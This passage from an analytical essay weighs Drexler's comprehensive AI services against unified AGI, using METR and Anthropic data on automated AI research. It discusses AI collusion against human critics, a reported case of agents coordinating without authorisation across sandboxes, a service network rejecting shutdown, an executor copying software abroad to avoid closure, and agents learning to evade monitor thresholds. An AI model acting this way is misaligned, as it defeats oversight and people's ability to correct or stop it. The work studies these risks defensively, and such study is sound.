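If U is six years, s is 10 and AI can speed up everything, the lag is 0.6 years, or about seven months. If AI can't speed up half the work, that half still takes three years and the other half takes 0.3 years, so the lag is 3.3 years.

| Speed-up | AI speeds up all the work | 10% stays at the old pace | 50% stays at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 6.0 years | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
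| 2 | 3.0 years | 3.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 0.06 years | 0.7 years | 3.0 years |

When half the work stays at the old pace, speeding up the rest a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves less than four months, so the fraction f matters much more than the speed-up s.

Once AI has crossed the collective threshold, it outperforms people at AI research along with everything else, so f would consist of waiting, not of thinking that only people can do well. Engineers may need to build chips and power stations, a training run takes time even if nobody makes a mistake, and a system that has to learn a job lasting months may need months of experience. If unification took eight three-month training runs, each dependent on the results of the one before, the lag would be at least two years however quickly AI could analyse the results. Developers could shorten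 the runs by using more chips, or do some of them at the same time. They could also choose to wait, for example to test whether a system was safe.

The model holds the speed-up constant, but better AI could speed up research further. Suppose research starts at twice the human pace, and the pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress. The first two years' worth takes one year, the next two take six months and the last two take three months. The lag is then 1.75 years, rather than the three years it would be if the pace stayed at twice the human one. If half the work in each stage must still be done at the human pace, the lag is about 3.9 years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict a much stronger effect, with many years of progress compressed into months. The feedback would be weaker if each advance were harder to find than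 the last.

U is the least certain of the three quantities and could be zero. Developers of general-purpose models are already working on unification, so any speed-up before the collective threshold may reduce the work left afterwards.

### How much AI research AI already leads

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI takes no part in the work. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under a person's close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI does everything without human involvement, including identifying the problem, deciding what to do about it and deploying a tested solution.

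Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI work carries risks. The result also depends on how one divides up the work, since a hundred routine repairs might count for more than the one idea that made a new model better.

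The share of the work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster research has become. If the 26 per cent had taken 26 per cent of researchers' time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else continued at the old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Research could also double in speed without Claude leading any of it, if Claude helped people do every task in half the time.

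Drexler expected a varied pool of services to automate research. The index describes a different form of automation at Anthropic, where about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the most-used internal platform. The company credits the work to Claude, its family of general-purpose models. If Claude eventually does all of AI research better than people, the system that could build a unified AGI will already have much of the breadth of one. This is a reason to expect a small U, although a system that excels at AI research might still need a specialised one to predict a protein's structure.

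### How much faster research has become

Anthropic and METR have also estimated the speed-up directly. In a May review of an earlier attempt, in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. A survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

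METR then spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

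Anthropic's recent estimates of the speed-up were slightly lower, at 1.5 or more in the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the toy model, with U at six years and f at zero.

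| Estimate | Speed-up | Time for six years of research |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | At most 4.0 years |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 3.5 years |
| METR, benchmark scores | 1.9 | 3.2 years |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 | 3.0 years |
| Anthropic staff, about their own work | About 12 | 0.5 years |

The staff estimate comes from informal polls on Slack, and METR regarded it as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's. The estimate could still be consistent with the others. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and the rest no faster, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. A related point about programming appears in a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa of METR. If researchers previously spent half their time on work other than coding, and research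 needs both in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double their output.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. On that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace.

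METR found that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said METR had concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

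Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which McCandlish defended by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to verify, so they may exaggerate the improvement. If progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, the later pace looks faster by comparison.

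These limits matter for the lag because U may consist largely of work that is hard to verify. A company could double the rate at which it improves a model's scores on programming problems, yet get little faster at teaching it to run a hospital or notice which experiment is worth doing.

### Extrapolating to full automation

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports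 that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment.

Extrapolating the share of automated work assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate as the most recently automated ones. They may be much harder, since companies automate the easier tasks first. But informed people have recently underestimated the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team didn't expect a substantial one, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

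*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Most of that evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. CSET warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. The speed-up in the toy model could therefore be anything from 2 to far more than 10 by the time AI crosses the collective threshold.

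### What the main forecasts ask

Another way to estimate the lag would be to compare the forecast dates for each threshold. The forecasts people quote for "AGI" describe different thresholds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. The survey defined this as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

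This definition refers to machines in general, so a collection of specialised systems would satisfy it. It resembles the collective threshold, but the machines must also be cheaper than people as well as better, and "every task" includes physical work such as folding laundry. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching this point by 2047, if science continued without major disruption.

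Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To count, it must be a "single unified software system" and not simply a set of subsystems joined together, each made for one of the question's tests. For example, the system should be able to talk about its progress while it assembles a model car.

The Metaculus tests include assembling that car, passing as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine, answering exam questions in many subjects and solving programming problems. A system could pass them all and still be worse than people at running a company or doing original science. The Metaculus question therefore requires much less ability than the AI Impacts survey does, though it requires more unity. During 2024 and 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was usually in the early 2030s.

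### Why subtracting the dates does not give the lag

Subtracting 2047, the forecast for machines in general, from the early-2030s forecast for a single system gives a lag of about minus 15 years. A negative lag is impossible if both forecasts use the same list of tasks, but here the test for machines in general was harder than the test for one system. The forecasters were also different people with different information.

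Wording can change forecasts greatly even within one survey. AI Impacts asked some researchers when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning machines could do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. This sounds close to high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined in terms of tasks, since occupations are made up of tasks. But the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. If forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event can differ by 69 years, a gap of five or ten years between the answers to two other questions is very weak evidence about the lag.

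Better definitions wouldn't solve the whole problem. Two forecasters could use the same definitions and each consider three equally likely scenarios. They could agree on when AI will collectively exceed humans, but pair those dates with different dates for a single system.

| Scenario | Collective threshold | Single system, first forecaster | Lag | Single system, second forecaster | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
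| A | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years | 2036 | 6 years |
| B | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year | 2040 | 5 years |
| C | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year | 2051 | 1 year |
| Median | 2035 | 2040 | 1 year | 2040 | 5 years |

Both forecasters would report medians of 2035 and 2040, which are five years apart, but the first forecaster's median lag is one year. The lag depends on which collective date goes with which single-system date, and that can't be worked out from the published medians. R&D automation makes the problem worse because it could affect both dates. If AI speeds up research sooner, the collective threshold might be reached earlier and the lag might also be shorter.

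Researchers could survey forecasters about the lag directly, asking them to suppose that AI crosses the collective threshold in a certain year and to estimate how much longer one system would take to cross the single-system threshold on the same list of tasks. The question would also have to specify whether a model that calls on separately trained specialists counts as one system. Otherwise, Dai could answer "a week" and Drexler "perhaps never" only because they define a single system differently, even if they expect the same machines.

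## Whether a collection of services is safer than one general system

During the lag, the most capable AI would be a collection of systems instead of a single one. Drexler thought this would make several familiar dangers easier to avoid. He argued that services would have little reason to seek power, that people could monitor communication between them, that the services could check one another's work, and that a group of them would not act as one agent.

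### Bounded tasks and the pursuit of power

Many safety researchers worry that an advanced AI would seek power almost regardless of its final goal. In about 1990, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible chess. It could serve that goal by turning every resource it can get into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom later argued more generally that an agent with almost any long-term goal will do better if it survives, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would share them.

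Drexler replied that protecting itself or buying computers helps an agent only if its aims extend beyond its current task. Google's translation network has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received, and a far more intelligent translator would have no more reason to do either. Bostrom himself held that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, and Drexler inferred from this that people could apply superhuman intelligence to small, short tasks.

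How short a task has to be depends on how quickly extra resources would pay off. Suppose a task takes W hours, and the system could spend d hours acquiring computers that would make it k times as fast. Acquiring them saves time if

d + W/k < W

which means that W must be greater than dk/(k − 1). If the computers take two hours to acquire and double the system's speed, they are worth having only for tasks longer than four hours. A translator that finishes in a second has nothing to gain. A service with 40 hours of work could finish in 22.

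Even with a time limit, a system can still have an incentive to seek resources, as in the 40-hour task. Drexler's services also have limited resources, and he wanted developers to train them with penalties for unintended effects on people. The safety of longer jobs depends on someone enforcing these further limits.

Even a very short task can give a system an incentive to influence the world. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that is rewarded for correctly predicting share prices. It might predict that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough investors believe the prediction, it could bankrupt the company and so come true. One remedy is to reward the system for predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. It then gains nothing by influencing investors.

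### What people can inspect

Drexler expected neural networks to remain hard to understand from the inside, so he proposed controlling what information they receive and monitoring what they pass to each other. A service can't pass on information it has never received and can't infer. For example, no system could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics alone. A monitor could also record which services a system calls. A system that organises food production would normally consult services for cooking and delivery, so a request for help making poison should raise an alarm.

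Some messages between services would be strings of numbers that people can't read. Developers could train another network to look for a particular kind of information in them, such as details of an image. If the network can't recover any, the message probably doesn't describe an image, unless a service has deliberately hidden the description.

Shah expected these advantages to shrink as developers trained services together, because it would become harder to establish what information each one lacked. General-purpose models create a similar problem. Drexler's limit on information applies to training as well as use, but a model trained on much of the internet has learned about poisons before anyone uses it in food production. Its developer can still restrict its tools and monitor its requests, but can't rely on it lacking that information.

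### Whether services would collude

People could ask several services for answers and have others look for mistakes or deception. A common objection is that superintelligent systems would collude against the people relying on them. Drexler thought developers could prevent this by choosing conditions that make collusion difficult.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
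| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Small | Ruins the deception |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to all | Single and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Incomplete |

He thought ordinary engineering already favoured the right-hand column. Developers want varied proposals, critics that compete to find faults, and fixed systems that start each problem with no memory of the last. Without that memory, a fixed system can't negotiate with the others over a series of problems.

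Suppose five critics each have a 50 per cent chance of joining a deception, and one honest critic is enough to expose it. If their choices are independent, all five join about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5). But if they are copies of one model given the same information, they may all make the same choice, and all five could join as much as 50 per cent of the time.

Similarity also makes copies convenient. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in agents sharing a base model, because this reduces misalignment within the group. But agents that cooperate more readily on their assigned work might also cooperate more readily on tasks they weren't assigned. A company that wants independent critics may have to pay for models from different developers, although copies of the model it already has would be cheaper.

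*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (restricted computing environments) had coordinated without authorisation. This is a reason not to rely on large numbers and separate environments to keep services independent. It doesn't suggest that a unified AGI would be safer, because its owner would probably run many copies, and testing one copy might not reveal what a thousand would do together.

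### A group with no single goal

A group of rational agents does not necessarily amount to one larger rational agent, though some researchers assumed it would. An agent is rational in this technical sense if its preferences meet certain conditions of consistency. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such an agent's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. A group can fail to meet these conditions even if every member meets them. Drexler points out that the conditions can be very easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does one that acts only once, since it has no chance to be inconsistent.

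Suppose three services rank three designs for a power station and choose between them by majority vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | A | B | C |
| Service 2 | B | C | A |
| Service 3 | C | A | B |

Services 1 and 3 prefer A to B. Services 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Services 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The group therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. A utility function u for the group would have to satisfy

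u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

which is impossible, because u(A) can't be greater than itself. Each service has a perfectly consistent ranking, but the majority preference is circular.

The services could add up scores instead. If a first choice is worth 3, a second 2 and a third 1, every design gets 6. But the size of a utility scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all of Service 1's scores by ten leaves its preferences unchanged. Design A then wins with 33, against 24 for B and 15 for C. Multiplying Service 2's scores by ten instead makes B win. This illustrates Drexler's point that there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one. Everitt and colleagues similarly found that a collection of services can be described as a set of agents but does not fit naturally into a single-agent view.

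The group could still be harmful. Suppose it prefers design A to B, B to C, and C to A, and an orchestrator decides the order of the votes. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. The orchestrator can therefore determine which design is chosen, so a group with no consistent goal can serve the goal of one component.

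The services may also agree on the most important question. Suppose there is a fourth option, D, which is to shut the project down, and all three services rank it last. The group still can't settle on a design, but it always rejects the shutdown by three votes to none. A group can therefore reliably favour its own survival even when its preferences are too inconsistent for a utility function.

Some harms don't require even that much agreement. Drexler notes that rational agents can interact in ways that leave all of them worse off than they had to be. He also accepts that an economy of services would tend to accumulate resources and improve its technology, as the present economy does. He calls such tendencies "tropisms" and thinks that treating them as a will would be like saying an ecosystem has one. That seems right, but an ecosystem can change in ways that are disastrous for the people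 living in it. The voting cycle defeats the argument that a collection must become one goal-directed agent, but whether a particular collection is dangerous still depends on how its members interact and what they can do.

### Who keeps strategic control

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo worried about what companies would do with AI services. If one AI system gives a chief executive strategic advice and another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep her once she can't improve on either. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that it would be dangerous for companies to consolidate their AI systems in this way, and thought this more relevant than other threats.

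Drexler expected armies and traders to hand over tactical decisions to AI, such as when to fire a defensive missile, because people are too slow to make them. But he saw little incentive to give AI the final say on strategy, which allows more time. American officials have planned and revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast response to an attack. People can likewise approve a strategy in advance and let machines react according to it.

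Drexler also argued that a system able to make excellent decisions could offer people a set of excellent options. A leader in a hurry could choose one by instinct without losing much. Letting the system choose instead would gain little, and it might choose something people would hate. He therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless more powerful people removed them.

That exception covers Ngo's chief executive, because a board can dismiss her. The board would hold the strategic authority, so people would still be in charge, though fewer of them. But their approval might not amount to control, because whoever writes the list of options largely determines the result. Many quick tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy that nobody chose. For example, a trading system could commit so much of a bank's money overnight that the directors have few options left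 in the morning.

The adviser's training affects how far people can trust the list. An adviser rewarded for good results has a reason to manipulate its client into choosing the option it expects to turn out best. Drexler would instead train the adviser to predict what the costs, benefits and risks of each option would be if the client chose it. The adviser then gains nothing by steering the choice. He conceded that competition might still favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear.

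Someone or something also has to coordinate the services. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo accepted that developers could keep many services bounded and focused on the present task, but he doubted they could do so for an overseer that assigns work to all the others. It would probably have to train on arbitrarily long tasks. If it developed goals of its own, it could use the services beneath it to pursue them. In the earlier calculation, acquiring extra resources was worthwhile for any task longer than four hours, and an overseer might run a project for two years.

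Developers could avoid this danger by building the overseer from bounded services too. But if the divided overseer performed worse, companies that used it would have to accept the lower performance, while their competitors might not.

Despite these objections, Ngo thought that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. He still wanted technical researchers to concentrate on unified agents, although he was less sure of this than of his other claims. He reasoned that a small reduction in a large risk can matter more than a large reduction in a small one. For example, reducing a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while reducing a 5 per cent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. These figures are illustrative and are not his estimates.

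### A plan maker joined to a plan executor

Wei Dai and Shah also disagreed about whether Shah's pair of services, an hour-long plan maker and a plan executor, would be safe. Shah first said that the pair could be generally intelligent without convergent instrumental goals, because each part had a bounded task.

Dai asked what would happen if somebody requested a plan to cure cancer. A one-hour limit wouldn't stop the planning service from proposing to eliminate cancer by eliminating people, or to deceive anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it. But someone in a hurry to build an AGI might remove the features that make plans readable and have the planning service write directly for a second service. Dai thought the pair would be safe if its designers had made it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from people. In that case, the corrigibility would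 matter much more than the division into services.

Shah conceded that he had been wrong about the pair of services. The instrumental goals would be "one level up", in the plan rather than in either service. He felt that this was a different and easier problem, but couldn't really say why.

Suppose step 40 of the cancer plan is to copy the project's software to another country in case the government closes the laboratory. By then the plan maker has finished its work. The executor copies the software because it is a step in the plan, just as ordering test tubes is. Neither service has a goal of surviving, but together they act to keep the project running.

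Here the dangerous goal is in a document, so people can read step 40 and delete it, or give the executor a different plan. They can also use a separate service to predict whether the public would approve of the plan. Shah thought that an AGI agent of the kind Drexler described would hide its plans inside itself and resist any attempt to change its goal. This gives the pair a practical advantage, though Shah agreed that it didn't clearly solve any major problem.

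The advantage is greatest when the plan is short and fixed. Nobody will read 100,000 steps carefully, and nobody can read a plan written in numbers that only the executor understands. If the plan maker also writes a new plan each time the executor reports an obstacle, the pair may treat people who try to stop the project as another obstacle. Each call to the plan maker still lasts only an hour, but the repeated cycle pursues the cure for years. People would then need to be able to change the instruction that starts each new cycle, because it contains the goal.

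Shah hoped that human checks would become standard practice if they were easy to include, since developers would gain little by removing them. Dai was thinking of a developer who removed them anyway. Both could be right, in which case the rest of the world would need some protection from that developer.

### Building defences before AGI agents appear

Drexler thought a well-prepared world could live with superintelligent agents that didn't share its values. AI services would first simulate contests between attackers and defenders. To leave a margin of safety, the simulated physical conditions would be unrealistically favourable to the attackers, and the results would show how large an advantage in resources the defenders needed. People would then deploy the successful defences, watch for dangerous physical capabilities and intervene before anyone could use them.

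Drexler's argument relies on power being relative. Bostrom warned of an AI with "superpowers", abilities in areas such as hacking or strategy that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent capable enough to take over today's world might have no such advantage in a world already full of equally capable services. Drexler also expected the defenders to have far more computers, factories and other resources than a newly built agent.

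Dai doubted that there would be much of a lag and asked where the time for preparation would come from. Even a moderate lag may be too short, because defence involves slow physical work. In the toy model of the lag, with a tenfold speed-up, six years of research takes 0.6 years if AI can speed up all of it and 3.3 years if half stays at the old pace. Suppose the first figure applies to building the agent, which is entirely software work, and the second to building the defences, which includes replacing equipment and negotiating inspections. The world is then exposed for 2.7 years, or about three years with a hundredfold speed-up.

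Governments could shorten this period by starting before the services become superhuman, and a new agent might need time to get enough resources to do serious harm. The record of general-purpose models gives little reason to expect a long lag, so these two possibilities are better grounds for hope. A dangerous agent could also appear before the single-system threshold.

Dai also saw a tension in Drexler's position. If an AGI agent would be hardly more capable than the services, ordinary policing of people who misuse services should be enough to stop it. Shah replied that Drexler had probably added the discussion of defence for readers who expected unified agents to be stronger. For those readers, the length of the preparation matters a great deal.

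Drexler called his proposal an abstract sketch and left many political questions open. One is how rival countries would tell defensive preparations from preparations for an attack, a problem that already drives arms races. Another is who would control surveillance extensive enough to detect every serious threat, since its operators would have great power over everyone else. He thought the familiar alternative, in which an AGI with good values takes control of the world, was worse because people couldn't agree on the values or trust the system to follow them, and powerful countries would try to stop it before it succeeded.

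### Misuse and other harms

Drexler lists several ways a collection of services could do great harm. People could use services to build a dangerous AGI agent, and criminals and hostile governments could do harm without one by using the services directly. For example, a service that finds flaws in software can help people repair the software or break into it. Drexler expects services to help detect and resist such attacks, but doesn't claim that defence would always succeed.

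Services can also cause harm without a malicious user. A legitimate service may destroy a competitor's business, put people out of work or reduce their privacy. Some services, such as games designed to be addictive or news selected for its appeal instead of its truth, harm the people who choose them. Drexler's example was XiaoIce, a chatbot trained to form supportive emotional relationships with people and have long conversations with them. Each conversation is a bounded task, but having one every evening could still harm a person.

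Drexler also worried that services might combine into something that behaved like an agent without anyone intending it. He considered this a real possibility because evolution had produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors, and he wanted researchers to study when it could happen. People might also create such an agent deliberately by giving an adaptable system an open-ended goal such as making money.

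Dai was disappointed that Drexler had given only three short paragraphs to "human safety problems", Dai's term for problems that come from weaknesses in people's own values and judgement. Drexler framed them as a matter of what people might choose to do with AI. Dai objected that AI would probably make them worse by default, for example by changing people's circumstances very quickly. He wanted designers to reduce the total risk from people and AI together, and feared that Drexler's framing would let developers conclude that they were only building a service and that its effects were somebody else's responsibility. Shah was more optimistic because the collection could include services that looked for disruptive effects and human blind spots. Those services would have to be trustworthy and available in time, and Dai thought this would be hard to ensure, even though people could easily assume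 it.

A collection may be harder to protect from misuse than a single system. The owner of a single system can see all of a customer's requests and refuse to help with a harmful project, but a customer of many services can divide the project into innocent-looking pieces and send each to a different provider. Drexler's method of watching which services a system calls would reveal the project only to someone who could see all the requests.

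### Safeguards for a network of agents

Testing each agent alone can miss harms that arise from what the agents do in combination. Suppose one agent is allowed to read customers' medical records, a second to summarise any text it receives, and a third to publish summaries. Each passes its safety test, but together they can put private records on the internet. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. A test of one algorithm wouldn't reveal the collusion. It may also be hard to say who is responsible, because each agent contributed only a small part of the result.

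They propose safeguards in four layers: market design, baseline safety for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. They don't expect any one layer to be enough, but hope each will stop some failures that get past the others.

Market design sets the rules under which agents deal with one another. The agents would work in a controlled environment, and people would approve consequential actions before they affect the outside world. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner, and firewalls would let an agent that runs code reach one that holds data only through a monitored gateway. Before accepting high-risk work, an agent would deposit money that it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it malicious or negligent. Agents would also pay for costs they impose on others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with material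 that was 95 per cent duplicate, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate.

Human approval quickly requires many reviewers. If agents make 10,000 consequential requests a day and each takes three minutes to review, the work takes 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. Looser controls would make the network more useful, but every connection to the outside world is a possible route for harm.

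Baseline safety consists of the standards an agent must meet before it can enter the market. The agent should resist malicious instructions from other agents, keep records that people can audit, and stop when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping is more complicated in a network because an agent may have delegated parts of its work, and the people in charge need a way to find and stop those parts too. Safety checks take time and computation, so careless agents might undercut careful ones unless customers will pay more for certified safety.

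Monitoring is meant to catch problems that the rules didn't anticipate. Software would follow transactions across the whole network and look for signs of collusion, concentrated power or sudden gains in collective ability. If the software raised an alarm whenever an agent made 1,000 transactions a minute, agents might learn to stop at 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some thresholds to be secret and to change over time. Automatic circuit breakers could slow or pause activity while investigators worked out what had happened.

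Regulation would give these arrangements legal force. Courts could hold a group of agents liable as a unit, much as they hold a company liable without finding one employee responsible for everything. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents or refuse to cover them. Governments could limit how much computing power one group controlled, and coordinate their rules so that dangerous agents couldn't escape them by moving abroad.

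Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. This resembles Drexler's argument about inspecting channels and has the same weakness: it works only if agents use the channels that regulators can see. The safeguards are also mostly proposals, many of which still need development, and an agent that operates outside the controlled market escapes most of them.

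The four layers would also share some central infrastructure, such as the register of identities. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might gain control of it. If each layer independently stopped 90 per cent of harmful actions, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But a 1 per cent chance that someone had captured the infrastructure and switched off every layer would raise that to about one in 100.
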